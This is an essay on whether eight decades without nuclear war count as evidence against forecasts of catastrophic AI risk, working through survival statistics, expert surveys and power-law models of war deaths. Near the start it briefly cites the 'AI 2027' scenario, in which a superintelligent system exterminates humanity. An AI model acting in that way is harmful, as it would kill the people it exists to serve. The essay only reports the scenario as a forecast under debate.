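# What the Nuclear-Era Survival Record Can and Cannot Tell Us About Catastrophic AI Risk

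## The argument from survival and the ideas needed to test it

The argument from survival is a reply to warnings that artificial intelligence could kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation. Its proponents point out that earlier technologies prompted similar warnings and that the catastrophes never came. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that they killed 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. Since then, nuclear-armed states have built tens of thousands of weapons, most of them far more powerful, but have not used one in war. Biotechnology is a newer example, since nobody knows of an engineered pathogen that has killed millions.

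The warnings about AI often come with numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to the economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?* The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote a scenario called "AI 2027" in which a superintelligent system exterminates humanity in 2030, has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites those figures as a sceptic and sets the scenario beside a comic song about nuclear holocaust that Tom Lehrer was singing in 1959. A doom argument is an argument that a technology is likely to kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation. The argument from survival is meant to lower people's confidence in doom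 arguments about AI, and it runs as follows:

1. Technologies that could kill a large part of humanity have existed for decades.
2. No such catastrophe has followed.
3. So either the risk was low or the warnings were unsound.
4. AI is relevantly similar to those technologies.
5. So doom arguments about AI deserve less belief.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and whether premise 2 is true depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Premise 3 is an inference from that history, and premise 4 is a comparison. The conclusion as written is modest, because someone who started with a higher estimate could accept the whole argument and still think AI has a several percent chance of killing everyone. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "relevantly", because how AI must resemble nuclear weapons depends on how one interprets premise 3.

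### Three versions of the argument

Writers fill in premise 3 with at least three different claims: that a forecast of catastrophe failed, that the international system is stable, and that society can restrain a dangerous innovation. They often don't separate these claims, though each would bear on AI in a different way. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, makes all three in a couple of lines. He recalls that in 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war, which did not happen. Mueller adds that the international system "has proved to be quite stable". This suggests to him that a *New York Times* editorial is right to hold that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to."

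In the first version of the argument, which can be called the rate version, premise 3 means that the system was stable in the sense that the yearly danger of nuclear catastrophe was small. The quiet decades are evidence for this, but they don't show why the danger was small. Leaders may have been prudent, or the weapons may have offered no gain worth the reprisal. To extend the argument to AI, premise 4 has to mean that AI's yearly risk is about as low as the nuclear risk turned out to be, or at least that a low rate for one feared technology is a fair guide to the rate for the next. The argument also requires that AI have a meaningful yearly rate of risk, and the two technologies may differ in this respect.

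The competence version adds that the decades were quiet because humanity manages dangerous technologies well. Mueller's example is the end of the Cold War, when the arms race, the division of Germany and the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe all ended with, as he puts it, scarcely a shot fired. A newspaper column, The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (2025), credits human ingenuity with a "fine track record" that should keep rogue technology in check. Beyond weapons, it cites the early fears about genetic engineering and the 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on whether five metals would become scarcer and more expensive over the decade. (Simon bet that they would not, and won.) This version of the argument doesn't need the technologies to be alike, but it does need Premise 4 to be a claim about those who manage them. The premise must say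 that whatever kept nuclear weapons in check, whether deterrence, treaties or careful command procedures, has a counterpart that will work on AI and arrive in time.

The prediction version is the most common in print. It addresses the other half of premise 3, claiming that the warnings were unsound because people who forecast doom are usually wrong. Miron lists the warnings from Hinton and others, writes "We have heard this before," and cites a 1946 warning from a committee of atomic scientists under Einstein that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization." He responds, "They have not." The science journalist Ronald Bailey opens *DON'T 'PAUSE' A.I. RESEARCH* with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who told *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Bailey adds failed forecasts of famine, mass extinction of animals and the end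 of cheap oil, and concludes that readers should discount fears of AI accordingly. In an earlier essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker likewise placed nuclear war in a series of doomsday fears that begins with overpopulation and has recently come to include robots.

The fullest statement comes from Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer on industrial society, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He traces the pattern back to the years after the First World War, when politicians and novelists expected the next war to destroy civilisation. The focus of nuclear fear later shifted from blast to lingering radioactivity and then, in the 1980s, to a "nuclear winter" caused by soot blocking the sun. Meanwhile, fears of overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a lethally hot planet came and went, and the latest fear is of AI. Landau-Taylor thinks that "the demand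 for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He believes each of these popular scares rested on the same unjustified inference that a catastrophe possible in principle was coming soon. But he does not treat the pattern as a refutation, and says readers should still judge each forecast on its own reasoning.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a post about how to answer this line of thought, summarizes it as an inductive argument that claims of human extinction are generally dubious because no such prediction has ever come true. In this version, premise 4 is about forecasters. It requires people who warn about AI to resemble the people who warned about nuclear war, in their evidence, their motives or the way their ideas spread, and it hardly matters whether a neural network resembles a bomb. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a link of roughly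 this kind. It treats nuclear war, and decades of films about it, as the template for later fears of uncontrolled science. It does not equate the technologies, since it describes nuclear weapons as the only technology yet built with the potential for existential catastrophe. Replies to the prediction version mostly concern which forecasts should count.

A person can accept one version and reject the others. If nuclear war was a real danger in 1979 but well short of certain, Morgenthau was wrong to call it unavoidable, but the rate was still not low. If no government ever had a good reason to fire first, the rate was low for reasons that had little to do with competence.

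### What the record contains

Premise 2 is a count of years, so it needs a definition of the event and a starting date. The survival record is the run of years since 1945 without nuclear war, plus a later, shorter run without a catastrophic engineered pandemic. The nuclear event can reasonably be defined in several ways, and the starting date depends on the definition.

The broadest event is any use of a nuclear weapon in war. A count that starts with the first test explosion, in July 1945, includes two uses, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The familiar count of zero starts after Nagasaki. A nuclear exchange, in which both sides fire, was impossible until a second country had the weapon, so exposure to that event begins with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

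A war can kill 10 million people without nuclear weapons. Both world wars killed more than that and, on the usual estimates, no war since has come near that toll. The relevant history therefore starts long before 1945, which is only a date when the danger may have changed.

A nuclear war could cause extinction or the end of civilisation only if arsenals were large. The CSIS commentary puts the requirement at many hundreds of bombs, and the American stockpile did not pass a thousand until the early 1950s, so exposure to this risk can hardly have begun earlier. It may never have begun, according to Landau-Taylor, who thinks people would record and rebuild after even a nuclear war that killed a hundred million. Extinction or the end of civilisation would also leave nobody to add it to the record.

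| Event | Exposure begins | Years to December 2026 | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of a nuclear weapon in war | August 1945, after Nagasaki | 81 | 0 |
| Nuclear exchange between two armed states | August 1949 | 77 | 0 |
| War killing 10 million, by any means | Long before 1945; counted here from the end of the Second World War | 81 | 0 |
| Extinction or end of civilisation | Early 1950s at the earliest | A little over 70 | 0 |

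The nuclear rows are nested. Zero uses of any kind means zero exchanges and zero nuclear extinctions, while the reverse does not hold.

The counts were still zero in the first days of December 2026, after a tense year. The United States and Israel had carried out months of strikes on Iran, starting in late February. At the start of November the broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed, without giving evidence, that Washington might be days away from a nuclear strike on an Iranian facility buried too deep for ordinary bombs. The White House replied that he had no insight into military planning. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) called such a strike very unlikely and noted that it would be the first use of a nuclear bomb since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 30 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened a conference on the treaty that bans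 nuclear weapons by saying that only their elimination could guarantee they will "never be used again" (*'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, allAfrica, 2026). The conference closed on 4 December with a declaration that expressed alarm at growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and at the modernisation of arsenals (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, Jiji Press, 2026).

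### Five ideas for reading a count of zero

How much 81 years of surviving the nuclear era should change someone's mind depends partly on what they thought beforehand. A *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. Suppose a friend is late for dinner one evening in five. Before you hear anything tonight, your prior that she will be late is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4.

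The evidence changes the odds through a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose the friend sends a message on half of the evenings when she is running late, and never when she is on time. Tonight she has sent no message. The probability of this is one half if she is late and one if she is not, so the likelihood ratio is one half. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by one half gives 1 to 8, so the chance that she is late falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent. If she never sent messages at all, silence would be equally probable either way, so the ratio would be one and the odds would not change.

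An *annual rate* is the expected number of events per year. A house whose pipes burst about once in twenty years has an annual rate of 0.05, and when the rate is that small, it nearly equals the chance of a burst in any one year. Rates let us compare forecasts with different deadlines. Russell's three-to-one odds against surviving from 1963 to the end of the century correspond to a steady rate of about 3.7 percent a year. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over thirty years corresponds to a steady rate of 0.35 to 0.75 percent a year, although people who worry about AI seldom expect the danger to be spread evenly.

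The simplest model of rare events, a *Poisson process*, assumes that events arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Wrong-number calls to a household behave roughly like this. A month without one does not make a call tomorrow any more or less likely. Buses on a timetable behave differently, because every minute of waiting brings the next one closer. If nuclear wars followed a Poisson process, people could learn something from a long quiet period about what the rate had been all along, but that period would not make the following year any safer.

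The events discussed so far have all been similar in size, but wars vary widely. A *heavy-tailed distribution* is one in which rare, very large events account for much of the total. For example, most books sell a few hundred or a few thousand copies, while a handful sell millions. Someone who looked at fifty titles picked at random could easily miss every bestseller and badly underestimate average sales. Human height isn't heavy-tailed, so the tallest person in a crowd of fifty barely changes the average. Deaths in war follow the same pattern as book sales, with the two world wars far above almost everything else in the twentieth century. This is why statisticians can look at the same decades since 1945 and disagree about whether large wars have become rarer or chance alone explains their absence.

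## What 81 years without nuclear war say about the annual risk

Suppose nuclear wars arrive as a Poisson process with a constant annual rate r. If we divide each year into n short intervals, the chance of a war starting in any one of them is r/n. The intervals are independent, so the chance of getting through all nT intervals in T years without a war is (1 − r/n)^(nT). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rT.

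With r at 1 percent and T at 81 years, the exponent is −0.81 and the chance of no war is 0.44. A cruder method, which treats each year as one trial and multiplies 0.99 by itself 81 times, gives the same answer to two decimal places. If the event is any use of a nuclear weapon in war and the count starts after Nagasaki, other rates give these results:

| Constant annual rate | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in a century |
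|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0003 | over 99.9% |
| 3.7% | 0.05 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.67 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1% |

The record nearly rules out a constant annual risk of 10 percent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war is about 1,500 times more probable at 1 percent a year than at 10 percent, so someone who thought the two equally plausible in 1945 should by now have almost entirely rejected the higher figure.

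The record does much less to distinguish between the rates lower down the table. The likelihood ratio between 0.1 percent and 1 percent is 0.92 divided by 0.44, or about two. A person who started at even odds between those rates would now favour the lower one by two to one, leaving a one-in-three chance that the higher one is right. Over a century, the lower rate implies a 10 percent chance of nuclear war and the higher rate 63 percent. The record would favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by twenty to one only after about 333 years in total without nuclear war, in the late 2270s.

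### The highest rate compatible with the record

Statisticians often turn a count of zero into an upper bound by finding the annual rate r at which T years without an event would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3.0/T, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 81 years, the bound is 3.7 percent a year. This "95 percent bound" doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower, because that claim also requires a prior.

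Bertrand Russell's 1963 odds also work out to about 3.7 percent a year, almost exactly the bound. Some published estimates are higher. The statistician Graves (2019) tabulated estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*. The lowest, 0.0001 percent, and the highest, 7 percent, both came from a 2013 study of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Graves rejected a constant 7 percent because it would have made a war 99 percent likely within 70 years. The record gives no comparable reason to reject the lowest estimate, which is about 37,000 times smaller than the bound.

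### Two single-number estimates and why they differ

The oldest way to get a single estimate instead of a bound is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear wars in 81 yearly trials, that is 1/83, or 1.2 percent. A prior proposed by the British statistician Harold Jeffreys leads to (s + ½)/(n + 1), which is 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent.

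Both methods use the same data, so the factor of two between them comes from their priors. Laplace's rule treats every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at the start, which puts only 1 percent of the prior probability on risks below 1 percent a year. Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 100 percent, and puts about 6 percent of the probability on risks below 1 percent a year.

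The priors also work like imaginary data. Laplace's adds one year with a war and one year without to the record, and Jeffreys' adds half of each. Since the real record contains no wars, the imaginary war makes up the whole numerator, and halving it halves the estimate. A thousand years without a war would lower both estimates but leave them a factor of two apart. One real war in the 81 years would bring them closer, to 2.4 and 1.8 percent. Neither prior seriously describes what an informed person believed in 1945, so there is little reason to treat 0.6 or 1.2 percent as a finding about nuclear weapons.

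The starting date matters too:

| Start of the count | Years | Events | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Nagasaki, August 1945 | 81 | 0 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| First Soviet test, August 1949 | 77 | 0 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Both sides well armed, 1955 | 71 | 0 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| End of the Soviet Union, December 1991 | 35 | 0 | 8.6% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Including 1945 as a year of use | 82 | 1 | 5.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

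The 1955 date comes from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, in which Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, starts the era of nuclear deterrence that year because, on the estimates he uses, each superpower had more than 2,000 warheads by then. He notes that a slightly different date would not change his argument, and the choice of date hardly changes the numbers across the first three rows.

Counting the 1945 war against Japan triples the Jeffreys estimate. There is a decent case for leaving it out. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) calls that war's relevance to the present highly questionable, in part because Japan did not know the bomb existed, so the threat of it could not have forced a surrender. Japan also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But whether to leave the war out depends on a judgement about which history resembles the present, which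 calculation can't settle.

The answer from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. Switching from years to months makes almost no difference, since 972 months without nuclear war give a chance of 1/974 a month, or 1.23 percent a year. Treating the whole 81 years as a single trial changes the answer much more. The rule then gives a one-in-three chance of war in the next 81 years, equivalent to a steady 0.5 percent a year, whereas the yearly version gives about one in two over the same period. The results differ because spreading belief evenly over the chance per year strongly favours high chances per 81 years. Before any data come in, the yearly version gives a 99 percent chance of war within 81 years, compared with 50 percent for the single-trial version. Jeffreys' approach avoids the problem when applied directly to a continuous rate, where it gives 0.5/81, again about 0.6 percent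 a year, whatever the unit.

### From one year to a century

The prior and data that give an annual risk estimate of 1.2 percent imply a 55 percent chance of at least one nuclear war over a hundred years. Compounding the 1.2 percent gives 70 percent, which is too high because it treats the estimate as the known risk in every year and ignores the uncertainty around it.

A simpler case, in which someone is evenly split between annual rates of 1.9 percent and 0.1 percent, shows where the difference comes from. Her estimate for next year is the average, 1 percent, which compounds to 63 percent over a century. But the higher rate implies a century risk of 85 percent and the lower rate about 10 percent, and the average of those is 47 percent. A first war can only happen once, so the higher rate adds less to the century's total than compounding the average implies. Each decade without nuclear war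 also makes the lower rate more plausible, so her estimate for the hundredth year, if there has been no war by then, is well below 1 percent.

With Jeffreys' prior, the corresponding correction is from 46 percent to 33 percent. Neither correction changes the estimate for next year, and both assume a fixed but unknown annual rate. If the risk were instead drawn independently each year around an average of 1 percent, a year without nuclear war would be no evidence about the next year's risk, and compounding the average would be correct. The real situation is presumably somewhere in between, with some features lasting for generations and others changing with each new government.

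### When the danger rises and falls

If the rate varies from year to year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout the period is exp(−S), where S is the sum of the yearly rates. The record therefore constrains only the total, not how the risk was distributed across the years. By the rule of three, S was probably below 3 over the 81 years. Ten years at 10 percent would add 1 to S, and the world would avoid nuclear war through such a decade 37 percent of the time. So the record is strong evidence against a rate of 10 percent a year sustained for eight decades, but weak evidence against that rate in the 1950s.

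Hardly anyone thinks the danger was spread evenly. Hellman, who puts the current risk at around 1 percent a year, to within an order of magnitude, believes the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. The people who managed the crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. James Scouras's *Framing the Questions* (2021) gives two of their estimates. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at "between one in three and even". Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. Some of the gap may arise because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war. If Kennedy's lower figure had applied to nuclear war and there had been no risk at any other time, the world would have had a two-in-three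 chance of avoiding nuclear war, the same as over 81 years at a steady 0.5 percent a year.

Officials' estimates fell steeply during the Cold War. An anonymous compiler of public figures, ajj (2022), in *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, traces them to their documents:

- A 1953 article on war damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the RAND Corporation, is the source for 10 percent a year.
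- A 1972 report by Jack Greene for the Office of Civil Defense, *The Case for Civil Defense*, is the source for several figures from the following decades. They include a RAND consensus of 1 percent in the early 1960s. For 1970, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a median of 0.5 percent and a mean of 1 percent, and the civil defence office had a median of 1 percent and a mean of 2 percent.
- A 1983 planning guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency is the source for 0.1 percent or less.

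The office whose work depended on the danger gave figures twice as high as the Joint Chiefs'. The lowest estimate dates from the year of a well-known Soviet false alarm. These are reasons not to rely on any single estimate, but together the estimates illustrate how little the record can refute. Suppose the annual rate was 10 percent throughout the 1950s, 1 percent for the next two decades and 0.1 percent from 1980 until the Soviet Union collapsed. Those rates add up to about 1.2 expected wars, which gives a 30 percent chance of no nuclear war from 1950 to 1991. Hirshleifer's figure looks absurd only if one extends it to 2026, and ajj notes that it rested on assumptions like those behind later estimates for years of heightened danger. In one such year, 2017, James Stavridis, a retired admiral, put the risk at 10 percent during the confrontation with North Korea. For normal conditions since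 the Cold War, the compilation gives official or formerly official estimates of 0.24 to 1 percent, and 0.11 percent from the insurance market Lloyd's.

Surviving the Cold War is evidence about today's annual risk only to the extent that the same factors still determine it, and several have changed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states with an estimated 12,187 warheads. In 1970 the United States alone had about 26,000. But military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year before. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits, and by December there were no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms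 Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the declaration set no timetable and did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American officials have been raising with Chinese officials allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

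Someone who thinks the Cold War was too different from the present to count can start in December 1991, which raises the upper bound on the annual risk to 8.6 percent. Someone who thinks the risk changed fundamentally when New START ended has only ten months without nuclear war to count, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of more than three nuclear wars a year. A compromise is to count each Cold War year as half a year. That leaves about 58 years of effective experience and a bound of 5.2 percent, though the data give no reason to choose one half over one quarter. In general, the period most like the present is the shortest, so it gives the loosest bound on the rate.

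### What experts and forecasters estimate

Forecasters can account for present conditions, which a count of years without nuclear war leaves out. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists on this question, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The researchers asked for the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

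The researchers emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Between March and May 2024, the first survey was completed by 110 qualified experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both groups wrote out their reasons, and the median participant spent nine hours on this survey and a second one about policy. Separately, 401 members of the public, recruited from earlier studies, answered a shortened version.

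Williams and colleagues converted the results of several older surveys into annual rates, and the same conversion works for their own. Spring 2024 to the start of 2045 is just under 21 years, so a 5 percent chance over that period corresponds to a steady rate of −ln(0.95)/20.7, or 0.25 percent a year.

| Group | Median, by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual rate | Middle half as annual rates |
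|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% | 0.05–1.0% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007–0.11% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% | 0.05–2.1% |

Alexander Sorg presented a later article version at Harvard in October 2025. The abstract in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) gives the same medians for experts and superforecasters.

These rates are for a narrower event than any use of a nuclear weapon, so they should be lower than estimates from the 81-year count, and the experts' median is below both Laplace's and Jeffreys'. The median expert would quadruple the forecast on learning that a deliberate detonation, other than a test, was going to happen before 2030. Someone who held both the median forecast and the median increase would therefore put the chance of 10 million deaths after such a detonation at only about 20 percent. The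 81 years without nuclear war offer no direct evidence of how often a small nuclear war would grow into a very large one.

The survey also suggests what specialists think affects the risk. The median participant would roughly triple their forecast if Russia and the United States fought a war with at least 500 deaths. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25 percent chance and would slightly more than double their forecast if it happened. Summits between adversaries would not change the median forecast, which is a reason not to expect the Shenzhen meeting to lower the risk much.

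It is harder to say how far to trust the numbers. Williams and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions with horizons of one to six months. The Carnegie Endowment adds that forecasters normally calibrate themselves against many past cases, and there are almost none for nuclear use. Scouras reviewed earlier estimates by prominent individuals and noticed that subjective judgements tended to be either 1 percent or 50 percent. He suspected that people's intuition on this question is coarse. He was also unimpressed by a 2005 survey of 79 security specialists for Senator Richard Lugar, in which estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The 2024 respondents were mostly based in the United States or western Europe, with very few from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

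The forecasts are also not independent of the survival record. Participants who gave low probabilities cited the absence of any nuclear use since 1945 as one reason. Lowering the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate because of that record therefore counts the same evidence twice.

The record can't settle the disagreement between the two groups either. The probability of 81 years without a catastrophe of this size is 0.82 at the experts' median rate and 0.96 at the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. The experts gave a 95 percent chance of no such catastrophe by 2045, and the superforecasters gave 99 percent. If none happens, the additional years will shift the odds between the two groups by about 4 percent in the superforecasters' favor.

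## Why the largest wars dominate the risk and rarely appear in the record

A count of years without nuclear war doesn't distinguish a war that would kill a hundred thousand people from one that would kill a billion. Yet the total harm from wars depends far more on their size than on their number. Correlates of War, the most widely used database of wars, lists 38 wars between states from 1946 to 2007, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths each, or about 3.5 million in all (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). The database's figure for the Second World War is 16.6 million, nearly five times as many. Adding one war on that scale to the 1946–2007 period would raise the average from about 93,000 to 517,000.

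### Richardson's two claims

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson compiled statistics on what he called "deadly quarrels", from homicides to world wars. He claimed that the sizes of wars between states from 1820 to 1945 follow a power law, so that the chance of a war killing x people is proportional to x^−α for a fixed exponent α. He also claimed that new wars begin as a Poisson process. The resulting model is stationary, meaning that neither the rate of new wars nor the distribution of their sizes changes over time.

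In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that Correlates of War records from 1823 to 2003. He found that a power law with an exponent of 1.53 (standard error 0.07) fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. To check the fit, he generated artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve. In 78 percent of these sets, the sizes deviated more from the curve than the real ones did, so the real wars are consistent with it. The power law does not hold for wars with fewer than 7,061 deaths.

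A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years. The check on timing gave 13 percent, which is well below 78 but not low enough to reject a Poisson process by the usual standards. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* disputes this part of the model. It found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 themselves follow a power law, including the gaps for individual pairs of countries. With gaps like those, the chance of a new conflict falls the longer a pair of countries stays at peace, whereas under a Poisson process it stays constant.

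### Averages that never settle

Clauset illustrates how unusual power laws are by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with today's average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall. Nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and then a giant whose height alone changed the average.

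The curve fitted to war sizes has no finite average. With an exponent of 1.53, a tenfold increase in size makes a war about 3.4 times rarer. Wars that kill between one and ten million people are therefore 3.4 times rarer than wars that kill between 100,000 and a million, but they are ten times as deadly, so they contribute about three times as many expected deaths. Wars that kill ten to a hundred million contribute three times as many again, and the contributions keep growing for as long as the curve continues, so their sum, the theoretical average, is infinite. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is also infinite.

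No war can kill more people than exist, so the true average must be finite, but its value depends heavily on the limit we assume for a war's size. If the limit is the Second World War's death toll, and any larger war on the curve is counted as exactly that size, the average for wars above the 7,061-death threshold is about 570,000 deaths. With a limit of 100 million it is 1.3 million, and with a limit of a billion it is 4 million. We cannot determine the right limit from the 51 wars in the fit, because none of them came near the higher ones.

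Other risks share this property. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists wars with cost overruns in information technology projects, detected frauds, and deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics.

### The same exponent in three conventions

Studies of war sizes report different exponents, so comparing them requires checking which one each study uses. Clauset's 1.53 describes the density, or the chance of a war of about a given size. Other researchers use the exponent for the chance that a war *exceeds* a given size, which is smaller by one, here 0.53. Researchers who use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare large events, usually report a "shape parameter", which is one divided by the exponent for exceeding a size, here 1.89. The average war size is infinite if the density exponent is 2 or less or, equivalently, if the exponent for exceeding a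 size is 1 or less or the shape parameter is 1 or more.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) and a later version of that analysis in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) report shape parameters. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018) reports the exponent for the probability of exceeding a given size. The table converts one figure from each analysis into the other two conventions.

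| Source and data | Density exponent | Exceeding exponent | Shape parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, battle deaths | 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, recorded deaths | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, adjusted for world population | 1.63 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Taleb, adjusted for world population | 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.88 |
| Martelloni and colleagues, adjusted for world population | 1.89 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
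| Martelloni and colleagues, largest wars, recorded deaths | 2.12 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

Only the last row implies a finite average, and only just. Its variance is still infinite.

### A war on the scale of the Second World War

Clauset's fit gives the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in four steps:

1. One new war every 1.91 years makes 52.4 wars in a century.
2. Of the 95 recorded wars, 51 reached 7,061 battle deaths. The same proportion of 52.4 is 28.1.
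3. The Second World War, with 16,634,907 battle deaths, was 2,356 times as large as the threshold. The chance that a war above the threshold grows that large is 2,356^−0.53, or 1.6 percent.
4. Multiplying 28.1 by that chance gives 0.46 expected wars per century. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.46), or 37 percent.

A person who mistook 1.53 for the exceeding exponent would get a chance of about one in 5,000.

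Clauset published a higher figure, 43 percent, because he refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and averaged the results. Averaging matters because the chance is so sensitive to the exponent. It is 55 percent at 1.46, one standard error below the estimate, and 23 percent at 1.60, one standard error above it. The expected numbers of wars at those two exponents are 0.79 and 0.27. Their average, 0.53, is more than the 0.46 from the central estimate because errors towards a heavier tail add more wars than errors towards a lighter tail remove. Over the full set of fits, Clauset expects 0.62 such wars per century, or one every 161 years.

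This calculation counts only battle deaths. Estimates of all deaths in the Second World War are several times higher, and Cirillo and Taleb use 73 million. The calculation also ignores population growth. In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller considered a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 percent of the world's population, a threshold the Second World War did not reach. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war* reports that he put the chance of such a war at about 13 percent in the next hundred years if wars continue at 50 per century. One percent of today's population is about 83 million people, and Clauset's central estimate gives an 18 percent chance of a war that large. Most of the gap between 13 and 43 percent therefore comes from the difference in the size of war considered.

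All these figures assume that the model is stationary, so that the wars of the nineteenth century are a fair guide to the twenty-first. Whether something changed after 1945 is disputed, but if nothing did, the central estimate gives a 69 percent chance of 81 years without a war as deadly as the Second World War.

### Cirillo and Taleb's corrected average

Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes on extreme risks, asked how much the average death toll of past wars understates the true average. They collected data on 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They counted civilians as well as soldiers, and included the killings under Stalin and Mao.

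The main calculation scales each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people by the middle estimate, when the world held about 240 million. That is equivalent to about 390 million deaths in 2015, so the rebellion moves ahead of the Second World War, which scales to about 228 million.

An ordinary power law would assign some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb avoid this by transforming the data before they fit a curve. If Y is a scaled death toll, L the smallest toll in the analysis and H the world population, they replace Y with

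Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This transformation hardly changes the tolls of past wars. The scaled toll of the Second World War rises from 228 million to 231 million. The increase is much larger for tolls that approach the world's population. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity becomes 5 billion, that of a war that killed 99 percent becomes 33 billion, and that of a war that killed everyone becomes infinite. The transformed tolls have no upper limit, so the standard methods for heavy tails apply to them.

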